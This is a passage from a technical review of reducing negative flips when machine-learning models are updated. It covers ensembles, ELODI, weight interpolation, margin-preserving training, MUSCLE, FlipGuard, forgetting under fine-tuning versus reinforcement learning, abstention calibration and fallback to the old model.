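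| ELODI, single networks | 30.95% | 23.10% | 2.11% | 9.96% |

ELODI prevented half of the negative flips without losing any positive flips. Focal distillation lost more than a quarter of the positive flips in the same kind of update because its teacher was the weaker model. ELODI's teacher is better than its student, but the smaller ResNet-18 still became slightly less accurate.

ELODI's NFR is also lower than the 2.92% of focal distillation, but the comparison is imperfect. Zhao and colleagues took that figure from Yan and colleagues' tests, in which an ordinary ResNet-50 made more errors than in their own. Focal distillation was also tested against an untreated old model. When Zhao and colleagues started from an untreated ResNet-18, new models trained with ELODI had more negative flips against it. Adding a second loss term that pulled the new model's logits towards the old model's reduced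 these flips. A team's first update with ELODI may therefore need some direct imitation of the old model.

### Which flips averaging removes

Zhao and colleagues trained several networks to tell Labrador retrievers from French bulldogs and plotted the two logits for each test picture to see what ensembles were changing. Some of the pictures that flipped negatively were close to the old model's class boundary, so a small shift in their logits changed the answer. Others were far from the boundary and flipped because their logits moved a long way. Between ensembles of three networks, the logits moved less, and fewer of the pictures far from the boundary flipped.

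They tested the explanation on all of ImageNet's classes with 256 ResNet-18 models. They split the models into halves, drew ensembles from each half and measured how much a picture's logits differed between the two ensembles. For the pictures they examined, the differences shrank as the ensembles grew, roughly as the variance formula predicts.

Ensembles thus mainly remove negative flips with large logit changes, including cases where the old model was confident. This matches the two-class example above, where averaging eliminated flips at a margin of 2 but left most of them at 0.2. There is stronger evidence for how these changes shrink than for how many flips lie far from the boundary. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the latter mostly with the two dog breeds.

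### Where ELODI works best

ELODI doesn't target a particular predecessor, so it suits products that need repeated updates. In a series from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, the NFR between any two versions was 2.04% to 2.25%, compared with 3.92% to 4.41% after ordinary training. ELODI also reduced the NFR from 0.93% to 0.29% when classifying news articles with BERT.

The method helps less when the new design is very different from the old one. In the move from ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161, the NFR fell by 31%, from 3.73% to 2.57%. In the move to Swin-Tiny, from a separate family of networks called transformers, it fell by 22%, from 3.77% to 2.95%. Even full ensembles had an NFR of 2.60% in the move to Swin-Tiny. Guiding the new network with an ensemble of the old design does not solve the problem. With eight ResNet-18s as teachers, ResNet-50 had an NFR of 2.06%, but its error rate rose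 to 26.82%.

For updates that add classes, two papers report different benefits from ELODI. Zhao and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18 trained on half of ImageNet's classes with a ResNet-50 trained on all of them, and found that ELODI reduced the NFR from 14.07% with ordinary training to 4.19%. Ricci and colleagues tested the same kind of update and found a reduction from 6.14% to 4.27%. The results therefore differ mainly in the NFR for ordinary training. Ricci and colleagues also found that limiting the loss to ten classes removed most of the benefit, leaving an NFR of 5.83%, whereas the restriction did no harm in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

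ELODI adds computation to training, because the team has to train eight extra networks and then run them all while training the final one. Storing their logits in advance would take less computation, but it raised the NFR from 2.15% to 2.38%.

### Mixing the old and new weights

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models. If the models have the same design, a team can average their weights instead, which produces a single model. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, apply this to a common kind of update, in which the network stays the same and the training data grow. They continue training from the old weights on all the data, old and new, and then calculate every weight of the final model as

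α · old weight + (1 − α) · new weight

The result is the new model when α = 0 and the old model when α = 1. This α is unrelated to the one in focal distillation.

Suppose a bank's classifier adds up a weight for each word in a message and labels the message as being about a missing card if the total is positive. The old model gives "lost" a weight of 3 and "stolen" a weight of −1, so it recognises a message containing "lost" but misses one containing "stolen". The new model gives them weights of −1 and 2, so it misses the first message and recognises the second.

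| α | Weight of "lost" | Weight of "stolen" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (new model) | −1 | 2 | Negative flip on "lost" |
| 0.1 | −0.6 | 1.7 | Negative flip on "lost" |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Both right |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | Old mistake on "stolen" returns |
| 1 (old model) | 3 | −1 | Old mistake on "stolen" |

Any α between 0.25 and 0.67 works, because each model is more confident where it is right than where it is wrong. If the old weight for "lost" had been 1 and the new one −3, α would have to exceed 0.75 to prevent the flip, which would bring back the mistake on "stolen".

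In this example, the mixed model's score is an exact mixture of the two models' scores. This isn't true of large networks, where averaging two good sets of weights can produce a very bad model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that averaging works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. But a shared pretrained model wasn't enough in Schumann and colleagues' test. When they fine-tuned the new model from the original pretrained weights, it ended up three times as far from the old model as one that continued from the old weights, and models along the line between it and the old model had high loss and low accuracy. The method therefore depends on having the old weights and continuing training from them.

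### Results for data updates

Schumann and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base to classify news articles, requests to a virtual assistant and questions to a bank. Each update increased the number of labelled examples by 43% to 150%. Cells give accuracy followed by the NFR, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Assistant requests | Banking questions | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
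| Old model | 81.8% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| Trained again from the pretrained weights | 83.4% / 3.3% | 86.2% / 3.0% | 88.0% / 3.4% |
| Trained onward from the old weights | 83.2% / 2.8% | 86.3% / 1.6% | 88.3% / 2.4% |
| Distillation from the old model | 83.5% / 1.5% | 85.8% / 1.5% | 87.9% / 1.7% |
| Weight interpolation | 83.4% / 1.4% | 85.5% / 0.8% | 88.0% / 1.5% |
| Interpolation with 16 averaged new models | 83.5% / 0.7% | 85.4% / 0.6% | 87.9% / 0.9% |

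Interpolation prevented more than half of the negative flips that retraining from the pretrained weights caused. Its advantage over distillation is clear only for banking questions, where it also lost the most accuracy. The average accuracy gain over the old model shrank from 3.4 points to 2.7, though Schumann and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained because the margins of error overlap. They chose the largest α that kept at least 90% of the accuracy gain on a separate set of examples, which gave values from 0.35 to 0.45.

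A team can change α without retraining the model. It only has to recalculate the weights and test the result, so it could respond quickly if users complained about new errors.

The last row of the table uses a "soup", the average of the weights of several new models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different seeds. Even without mixing in the old weights, a soup of 16 models had the same NFR as an ensemble of 16 on all three tasks, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the ensemble's. The soup takes only as much compute to run as one model, though training still takes 16 runs. Most of the gain came from the first four models.

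A further variant lets the mixture differ from weight to weight. It estimates the importance *F* of each weight to the old model from how strongly the probability of the right answer responds to a small change in that weight. The estimate averages the squared slope of log *p* over the examples and rescales it. The final weight is

(α · *F* · old weight + (1 − α) · new weight) / (α · *F* + 1 − α)

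For the word "lost", with α = 0.4, an importance of 1 gives a weight of 0.6, as before. An importance of 4 gives 1.9, closer to the old weight, and an importance of 0.1 gives −0.75, closer to the new one. Weighting by importance lowered the NFR in four of six tests but raised it in the other two, including from 1.4% to 2.0% on assistant requests.

When an update adds classes, the old weights have not been trained on them, and accuracy on those classes collapses once the old weights dominate. The rule therefore gave smaller values of α, from 0.1 to 0.35. Compared with retraining from the pretrained weights, interpolation reduced the NFR from 3.2% to 1.4% on assistant requests and from 2.8% to 1.0% on banking questions. On news articles, where the old model had been trained on three of the four topics, interpolation did not help, with an NFR of 3.6% compared with 3.5% for retraining.

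These experiments used small training sets of 120 to 1,500 examples. They tested only single updates, so they don't show whether repeated mixing would gradually hold a model back. Schumann and colleagues also warn that preserving old predictions can preserve harmful biases.

The same formula can also help larger language models stay safe after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) mixed the weights of safety-trained models with those of versions fine-tuned for tasks such as medical advice. The mixtures complied with fewer harmful requests than the fine-tuned versions, often with no loss on the task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) mixes only the layers in which fine-tuning has weakened safety. Both studies report average rates, which can improve even if a model stops refusing some individual requests.

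### Keeping room for the old classes

Adding classes causes more negative flips than most other updates, and neither ensembles nor ELODI directly addresses the cause. Ricci and colleagues trace these flips to shrinking margins, where an image's margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class.

New classes reduce margins by taking up space. If a network describes each picture with only two numbers, its classes divide a circle into sectors. Five equal sectors span 72 degrees each, and ten span only 36. Real networks use many more numbers, but training still spreads the classes as far apart as it can, so adding classes brings neighbours closer together. New classes can also resemble old ones. When Ricci and colleagues added dogs to a small model already trained on cats, the two groups interfered with each other. With a smaller margin, a slight difference between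 training runs is enough to cause a flip.

Margin-preserving training adds a constant *k* to the logits of all new classes when calculating the loss, and removes it at inference. For example, suppose an image from an old class has a logit of 3 for the correct class and 2 for a new class, and all other classes are negligible. Ordinary training gives the correct class a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. With *k* = 1.5, the new class's logit becomes 3.5, so the probability falls to 0.38 and the loss rises to 0.97. Training then keeps pushing the two original logits apart, and the margin between them has to grow from 1 to 2.5 before the loss returns to 0.31.

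For pictures of new classes, the constant has the opposite effect. If the new class is right and leads by 1, its probability rises from 0.73 to 0.92, so training does less to improve it. To limit this effect, Ricci and colleagues use focal distillation from two teachers, the old model and an ordinarily trained new one, so the method still partly imitates the old model.

The table shows updates from 500 to 1,000 ImageNet classes. The old model's error rate was 25.55%. The error on new classes can be calculated from the other two error rates, since the test has the same number of pictures from old and new classes. The margin-preserving rows use the KL version of distillation.

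| Update and method | Error, old classes | Error, new classes | Error, all classes | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network: ordinary | 28.40% | 37.36% | 32.88% | 9.15% |
| Same network: ELODI | 27.28% | 36.98% | 32.13% | 7.61% |
| Same network: margin-preserving | 24.68% | 40.84% | 32.76% | 6.09% |
| Larger network: ordinary | 22.32% | 30.44% | 26.38% | 6.14% |
| Larger network: ELODI | 20.42% | 28.30% | 24.36% | 4.27% |
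| Larger network: margin-preserving | 19.23% | 30.67% | 24.95% | 3.79% |

Margin-preserving training had the lowest NFR in both updates and needed one extra network, while ELODI needed eight. With the same network, it made the new model slightly better than the old one on the original classes. Its NFR was also lower than ELODI's on CIFAR-100 (9.26% compared with 10.56%) and when Ricci and colleagues retrained only the classifier of a pretrained network (3.26% compared with 4.97%).

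With the same network, errors on the new classes rose by 3.5 points compared with ordinary training, which almost cancelled the improvement on the old classes. The overall error rate does not show this increase. The trade-off may not be worthwhile if the update was meant to recognise the new classes. ELODI had the lower overall error rate in both updates.

Both parts of the method contribute. The constant alone gave an NFR of 7.71%, and focal distillation from the old model alone gave 8.09%. In a small test on CIFAR-10, two teachers without the constant gave results similar to focal distillation from the old model alone, with a slightly lower error rate. A team also has to find a suitable *k* by experiment. The value used was 1.5 for ImageNet and 4 for CIFAR-100.

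### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on what the update changes and what the team still has from the old model. Focal distillation needs only the old model's outputs, while weight interpolation needs its weights and an unchanged architecture. ELODI doesn't need the old model, but works best if the team also trained that model with ELODI. The figures below come from different tests, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Each arrow goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with the method.

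| Method | Update it suits | Access needed | Cost per prediction | Negative flips | New model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Retraining, or a modest improvement | Old model's outputs on the training data | One model | 4.89% → 2.92% (larger network) | 25.85% → 26.53% |
| Ensembles of 16 | Retraining or a new design, if running cost hardly matters | Training data; ideally an ensemble as the old model | 16 models | 4.89% → 1.64% (larger network) | 25.85% → 22.20% |
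| ELODI | A series of updates, including new designs | Training data and eight extra networks; ideally an old model trained the same way | One model | 4.30% → 2.11% (larger network) | 24.66% → 23.10% |
| Weight interpolation | More data, same network | Old model's weights and training data | One model | 3.0–3.4% → 0.8–1.5% (three text tasks) | Unchanged on two tasks, 0.7 points higher on one |
| Margin-preserving training | Added classes | Old model's outputs, training data and one extra network | One model | 9.15% → 6.09% (same network) | 32.88% → 32.76% overall, but 3.5 points higher on new classes |

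## Updating large language models

Negative flips are harder to define for free text than for a classifier's labels. Two summaries of a conversation may share few words yet both be good, or one may be slightly better than the other. A tester must decide how much worse an answer has to become before it counts as a negative flip.

Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many teams take somebody else's base model and train an adapter for each task. An adapter is a small set of added weights that corrects the base model's weights, which stay fixed. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, two thin matrices of width 128 hold about 1 million weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Because an adapter corrects one particular set of base weights, a team that adopts a new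 base model has to retrain all its adapters.

### Retraining adapters with MUSCLE

Echterhoff and colleagues measured the flips this causes. They trained adapters in the same way for both models in each of four pairs. Llama 1 to Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 are updates between models of similar ability, with 7 billion weights each. Phi 1 to 1.5 and Phi 1.5 to 2 are larger jumps within a series of small Microsoft models. The four tasks were choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), choosing the more sensible of two solutions to an everyday physical problem (PIQA), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and summarising chats (SAMSum).

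Ordinary negative flips work for the first three tasks. For summaries, Echterhoff and colleagues first calculate a difference for each chat:

*D* = score of the new summary − score of the old summary

They use the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person, but any score would work. The smooth NFR is the share of inputs whose score falls (*D* below zero), and the smooth positive flip rate is the share whose score rises (*D* above zero). Two other measures give the average loss and the average gain. Suppose *D* is +10, +2, −1, −1 and −1 on five chats. The average score rises by 1.8 points even though the smooth NFR is 60%, because the average gain is 6 points and the average loss is only 1.

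The smooth NFR is hard to interpret without those sizes. In the Llama update, the average ROUGE-1 score rose only from 32.1 to 32.3, and the smooth NFR was 49%. An update that reworded every summary at random would also lower about half of the scores.

Their remedy, MUSCLE, trains a second adapter for the new base model, using both versions as teachers:

1. Train an ordinary adapter on the new base model. This gives the new task model.
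2. Copy that adapter. The copy is the compatibility adapter, and only the copy changes from here on.
3. Run the copy on the training texts and check, at each token, whether its most probable token is the correct one.
4. Where it is correct, pull the copy's probabilities towards those of the new task model. Where it is wrong, pull them towards those of the old task model.

For example, a training summary might read "Anna will call Ben on Tuesday". If the copy correctly predicts "Anna", it is trained to match the new task model on that token. If it predicts "Monday" instead of "Tuesday", it is trained to match the old task model on that token, even if the old model would also have written "Monday". The finished system runs only the new base model and the compatibility adapter, so it takes no more compute to run than an ordinary update.

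The MUSCLE rule does not check whether the old model is right before following it. When Echterhoff and colleagues tested the rule on PIQA in the Llama update, it prevented 34% of the negative flips, compared with 26% for following the old model on every token and 20% for following it only on tokens that it got right. Yan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues had also found that a new model benefits from imitating more than just the old model's correct answers.

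In the table, arrows point from an ordinary new adapter to MUSCLE.

| Task and update | Old accuracy | New accuracy | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7% | 72.9% → 79.5% | 10.3% → 6.1% |
| HellaSwag, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 72.2% | 71.5% → 78.1% | 10.5% → 6.4% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 32.4% | 69.8% → 69.9% | 2.5% → 2.3% |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8% | 78.0% → 77.9% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
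| PIQA, Llama 1 to 2 | 74.9% | 74.8% → 79.3% | 11.6% → 7.6% |
| PIQA, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 74.7% | 75.5% → 78.9% | 9.9% → 7.0% |
| PIQA, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 59.0% | 74.7% → 74.7% | 7.8% → 7.7% |
| PIQA, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 74.7% | 78.8% → 78.9% | 6.2% → 6.1% |
| GSM8K, Llama 1 to 2 | 24.5% | 33.1% → 36.7% | 8.5% → 7.6% |
| GSM8K, Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 26.7% | 29.9% → 31.8% | 11.6% → 10.6% |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4% | 30.0% → 27.0% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
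| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0% | 48.2% → 50.7% | 5.9% → 4.2% |

The best result is in the first row, where MUSCLE prevented 41% of the negative flips. It did well on both multiple-choice tasks when the two versions were about equally accurate. When the new version was much better, MUSCLE usually made little difference, and it raised the NFR on HellaSwag by 8% in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and imitating it lowered the new model's accuracy by three points. On the summaries, MUSCLE lowered the smooth NFR by between 16% and 27%.

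Much of the benefit comes from higher accuracy. In the first row, the relative NFR with the ordinary adapter was 52%. At that relative NFR, the compatibility adapter's lower error rate would have reduced the NFR to 7.8%, so the gain in accuracy accounts for about 60% of the improvement. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the compatibility adapter combines the knowledge of both versions. But it also gets more training, because it starts from the finished ordinary adapter. Every variant they compared on PIQA used the old model, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

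MUSCLE compares probabilities token by token, so the old and new models must divide text into the same tokens. It therefore can't be used for an update such as Llama 2 to Llama 3, which changed the vocabulary. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test whether the new model picks up biases from the old one.

### When a judge decides which answer is better

Other updates train a model towards answers that people prefer, for which there may be no reference text. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied two such methods. In PPO, the model writes answers and learns from scores from a reward model, a separate network that predicts human preferences. In DPO, the model learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

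FlipGuard adds a term to the loss, −γ · log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the new model assigns to the better answer. The term applies only where the update seems to have done harm. With PPO, that is when the reward model scores the old model's answer higher than the new model's by more than a small margin. With DPO, it is when the old model gave the preferred answer a clearly higher probability than the new model does.

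The measured rate of negative flips depends heavily on the judge. After ordinary DPO training on a general collection of requests, 56% of the new answers were worse than the old ones according to a reward model, 40% according to GPT-4 Turbo and 24% according to Llama 3 70B. FlipGuard lowered these figures to 47%, 32% and 21%. Applying FlipGuard's term to every example, not only the harmed ones, did almost as well (46%, 32% and 24%). Restricting the term to harmed examples mattered more on a Chinese dataset about safety and responsibility, where GPT-4 Turbo rated 54% of answers worse after ordinary DPO, 42% with the term on every example and 28% with FlipGuard. With three other starting models, FlipGuard never lowered the rate by more than four points.

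Zhu and colleagues also found lower performance outside the preference task. Ordinary DPO cut accuracy on school mathematics from 39.9% to 5.5%, but the average over six benchmarks fell by less than two points because three others improved. With FlipGuard, accuracy on mathematics was 24.7%.

### Training that forgets less

Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting for this kind of loss, in which a model trained on a new task gets worse at things it could already do. Two studies from 2025 compare how much forgetting is caused by two common training methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. These answers are called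 on-policy data because the model being trained has just produced them.

Both studies measure how far training moves a model with the KL divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over possible answers, it is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = the sum over all answers of *P* · log(*P* / *Q*)

The result is zero if the distributions are identical, and it generally changes if *P* and *Q* trade places.

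Suppose a question has two correct answers. Before training, a model gives the first a probability of 50%, the second 10%, and wrong answers the remaining 40%. Reinforcement learning that only removes the wrong answers leaves the correct ones in their old proportions, at 83% and 17%, and the KL divergence, KL(new ‖ old), is 0.51. Supervised training on only the second answer raises its probability to 100%, and the divergence is 2.30. Both models are always right, but the supervised one has moved much further from the old model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct model with the smallest divergence from the starting point.

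They fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and fine-tuned a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and older skills that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning each reached. As performance on the new task improved, average scores on older skills stayed nearly unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply when the new task was mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights faced the same trade-off when trained on the chemistry questions with supervised fine-tuning.

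To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a network first learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even digit and any odd digit for an odd one. Across hundreds of runs, the divergence KL(old ‖ new) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

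Two further experiments in the small test suggest that forgetting depends more on the training answers than on the algorithm. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as the reinforcement learning itself.

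In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting as the average drop in accuracy across a mathematics benchmark, two safety tests and the tasks a model had not trained on. Each table cell gives the gain on the new task and then the drop elsewhere, in percentage points, with a negative drop meaning an improvement.

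| Model and new task | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

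Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Removing this penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on instructions, so Chen and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data. They also got most of the benefit with less computation by using supervised training and collecting new answers from the Qwen models at the start of each pass through the data. This caused little or no forgetting, while supervised training on correct answers that the model wrote once, before training began, still caused severe forgetting.

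The studies disagree about how closely KL divergence tracks forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues call the link an empirical law of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 in their two smallest models, which means divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But when they compared supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers with supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, the version with the larger divergence forgot less in four of six comparisons.

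The test by Chen and colleagues is demanding because it pools tasks on which the divergence has very different scales. After supervised training on another model's answers, the smaller Llama model had a divergence of 48 on the knowledge task and 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzle, although its performance on other tasks dropped by similar amounts. The test also estimates each value from only 100 examples. Neither problem explains why the ranking fails as often as it does within a single model and task. Teams can use the divergence as an early warning because measuring it requires no tests of older skills, but they still have to run those tests before release.

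Neither study counted negative flips, which an average drop can hide. Chen and colleagues also averaged safety with other skills, so their result can't show which refusals changed.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, did compare answers question by question, for nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They subtract the flips that lucky guesses would produce. With *k* options per question, this correction is

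(old error rate) / (*k* − 1) × (new error rate)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with four options and no positive flips, the NFR is 10% and the correction is 0.2 / 3 × 0.3 = 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

Training base models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the highest rates for questions about culture and factual knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found similar patterns whether models were trained on step-by-step reasoning with supervised or reinforcement learning, so they did not report the two separately. This suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning may be smaller outside controlled experiments, but it doesn't refute the other two studies, because Harmon and colleagues compared existing models that differ in more than the training method. They also found that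 merging the weights of models did not reliably reduce forgetting, although Schumann and colleagues had used merging to reduce flips on small classification tasks.

### Adding abstention without losing correct answers

An update can also be a new rule about when to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, published in November 2026, starts with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Fine-tuning on 677 answerable questions had corrected 57 of the model's errors on the test set and introduced 29 new ones. The next goal was to make the model choose "none of the above" when a question has no answer, for example because the right option is missing or the image belongs to a different question.

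In the study's method, ReFrain, a simple linear classifier reads the unchanged model's logits for the first token of the answer and produces a score, which is low when the question looks unanswerable. If the score is below a threshold τ, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". The calibration rule sets τ to

the largest threshold for which (correct answers lost) / (answerable calibration questions) ≤ ε

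where ε is the loss that the owner will accept. With 2,406 answerable calibration questions and ε = 0.5%, the threshold may cost at most 12 correct answers. With ε = 0, it can be no higher than the lowest score of any question that the model answered correctly.

The rule can only turn an answer into an abstention, so it cannot correct an old error on an answerable question. The table gives results for 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable test questions. The last column shows how many of the 57 newly corrected answers remained.

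| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected | New corrections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention step | 54.6% | – | – | 57 |
| ReFrain, ε = 0 | 61.9% | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| ReFrain, ε = 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0 | 55 |
| Same score with the usual 50% cut-off | 92.2% | 298 | 0 | 45 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA, a trained adapter | 64.7% | 62 | 41 | 40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning to abstain | 87.5% | 140 | 33 | 23 |

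The trained adapter lowered accuracy on answerable questions by only 0.37 points, because its corrections offset most of its losses. Ordinary fine-tuning declined many more unanswerable questions than ReFrain did, so an owner who cares most about avoiding wrong answers to such questions might accept the 140 losses from fine-tuning.

ReFrain's losses can exceed the calibration limit on new data. At ε = 1%, it lost 70 correct answers on the test set, or 1.24%. For ε = 0, with 183 groups of calibration questions, the probability of any loss on a new image's questions is provably at most 1 in 184, if the image comes from the same source as the calibration images. Across the 416 groups in the test set, the chance of at least one loss could still be about 69%.

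A later test kept the thresholds fixed and used 228 new questions about science diagrams, each with its options in several orders. Neither ReFrain setting lost a correct answer, and the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 22% to 42% with ε = 0 and to 66% with ε = 0.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 71%, and it lost 4 of the 912 answerable versions while correcting 5, so the number of correct answers it loses varies a great deal with the questions. The owner has to recalibrate ReFrain's threshold whenever the model or prompt format changes.

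### What an outside customer can use

MUSCLE and FlipGuard change a model's weights and need the old model's outputs during training, so they suit teams that run their own models. Customers of a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, often receive only text. If the provider offers fine-tuning, a customer could try the cheaper method of Chen and colleagues, which they tested only on models with public weights. The method collects the model's answers, trains on the correct ones for one pass, and repeats.

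ReFrain needs no training of the answering model, but its usual score requires the logits for every possible first token, which a provider may not reveal. Its calibration rule works with any score, but the substitutes were much less effective. With ε = 0.5%, the usual score raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer from 54.6% to 74.1%. Using the model's highest token probability instead raised it to 59.3%. Using a separate image-and-text model, which needs nothing from the answering model except its answers for calibration, raised it to 56.6%.

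Customers can compare versions before switching. *RAGFlip* (2026) does this for retrievers, the search components that find documents for a language model to read. It leaves the replacement retriever unchanged and records which queries get better or worse results. Customers can check a hosted model the same way while the provider keeps the old version available, by sending their own test cases to both versions, several times each if the answers vary.

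## Keeping the old model for inputs at risk

Training rarely removes every negative flip. A team that still has the old model can run it alongside the new one and choose between their answers for each input. Sheng and Lu call this selective fallback. Its simplest form changes neither model, so a team that can't retrain the new one can still use it.

### What a fallback gains and loses

Sending an input back to the old model affects accuracy in only two cases. If the input is a negative flip, the fallback repairs a new error. If it is a positive flip, the fallback brings back an old one. The change in accuracy is therefore

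(negative flips sent back − positive flips sent back) / all inputs

Suppose an update causes 400 negative flips and 900 positive flips on a test of 10,000 inputs. Sending a random tenth of the inputs back to the old model fixes about 40 errors and brings back about 90, so accuracy falls by half a percentage point. To break even, a router must send back negative flips at 2.25 times the rate of positive ones. If it catches 30% of the negative flips, accuracy still falls if it also sends back more than about 13% of the positive ones.

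Choosing which inputs to keep on the old model gets harder as the new model's improvement grows. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade search results from 0 to 3 and compared the grades with human ones. When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, 6.7% of the grades went from right to wrong and 21.8% from wrong to right. To be more accurate than Llama 3.1 alone, a router would have to send negative flips back to Llama 3 at more than three times the rate of positive flips.

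A team can sometimes choose a model for each task instead of predicting individual flips. On one of Yu and colleagues' two test collections, GPT-5 mini matched the human grade less often than GPT-4o mini (35.6% compared with 55.8%). With a different prompt, which breaks the judgement into separate questions about each passage, GPT-5 mini matched the human grade more often (45.1% compared with 39.0%). A team using both prompts could keep the old model for the first and adopt the new one for the second.

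### Trusting the more confident model

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* proposes using the new model's answer only if the new model is more confident than the old one. The paper proves that this can't lower accuracy if both models are perfectly calibrated, which means, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

On CIFAR-10, the rule lowered the NFR from 6.4% to 2.5%, compared with 4.4% for distillation and 2.2% for ensembles. A stricter version, which also requires the new model to have been more confident on average during training, lowered it to 2.0%. Positive flips fell by a similar amount, so accuracy hardly changed.

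The rule can't repair a flip when the new model is wrong and more confident than the old one. Better calibration didn't help, because both networks were overconfident in much the same way. With the overconfidence corrected, the rule switched models on 324 pictures, fixing 20 errors and introducing 29.

### Gated fusion

Lai, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatibility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion*, train a small network, the gate, to decide how much to trust each version. The gate reads the new model's internal representation of the input and produces a weight *a* between 0 and 1. The system then combines the logits:

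(1 − *a*) · old logits / *T* + *a* · new logits

*T* is a constant that scales the old model's logits. Suppose *T* is 1, the old model favours "positive" for a film review by 2, and the new model favours "negative" by 1. The combined answer is "positive" by 0.5 when *a* = 0.5 and "negative" by 0.4 when *a* = 0.8.

The old model stays fixed throughout training. The new model trains alone until the last pass through the data, when the gate trains with it. If the gate trained from the start, it would quickly learn to rely on the old model, which is already trained. If the old model is right and the new one wrong on a training example, the loss falls when the gate lowers *a*.

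The table shows updates from BERT-base to BERT-large and to ELECTRA, a model the same size as BERT-base but pretrained on a different task. The fixed mixture combines the two models' logits with the same weight for every input.

| Task and new model | NFR, ordinary | NFR, fixed mixture | NFR, gated fusion | Accuracy, ordinary → gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT-large | 2.18% | 1.06% | 0.78% | 93.12% → 93.05% |
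| Paraphrases, BERT-large | 4.12% | 1.67% | 1.18% | 87.40% → 87.45% |
| Questions and passages, BERT-large | 2.72% | 1.04% | 0.73% | 92.22% → 92.24% |
| Film reviews, ELECTRA | 1.63% | 0.89% | 0.71% | 95.00% → 95.02% |
| Paraphrases, ELECTRA | 3.73% | 3.28% | 2.40% | 88.58% → 88.68% |
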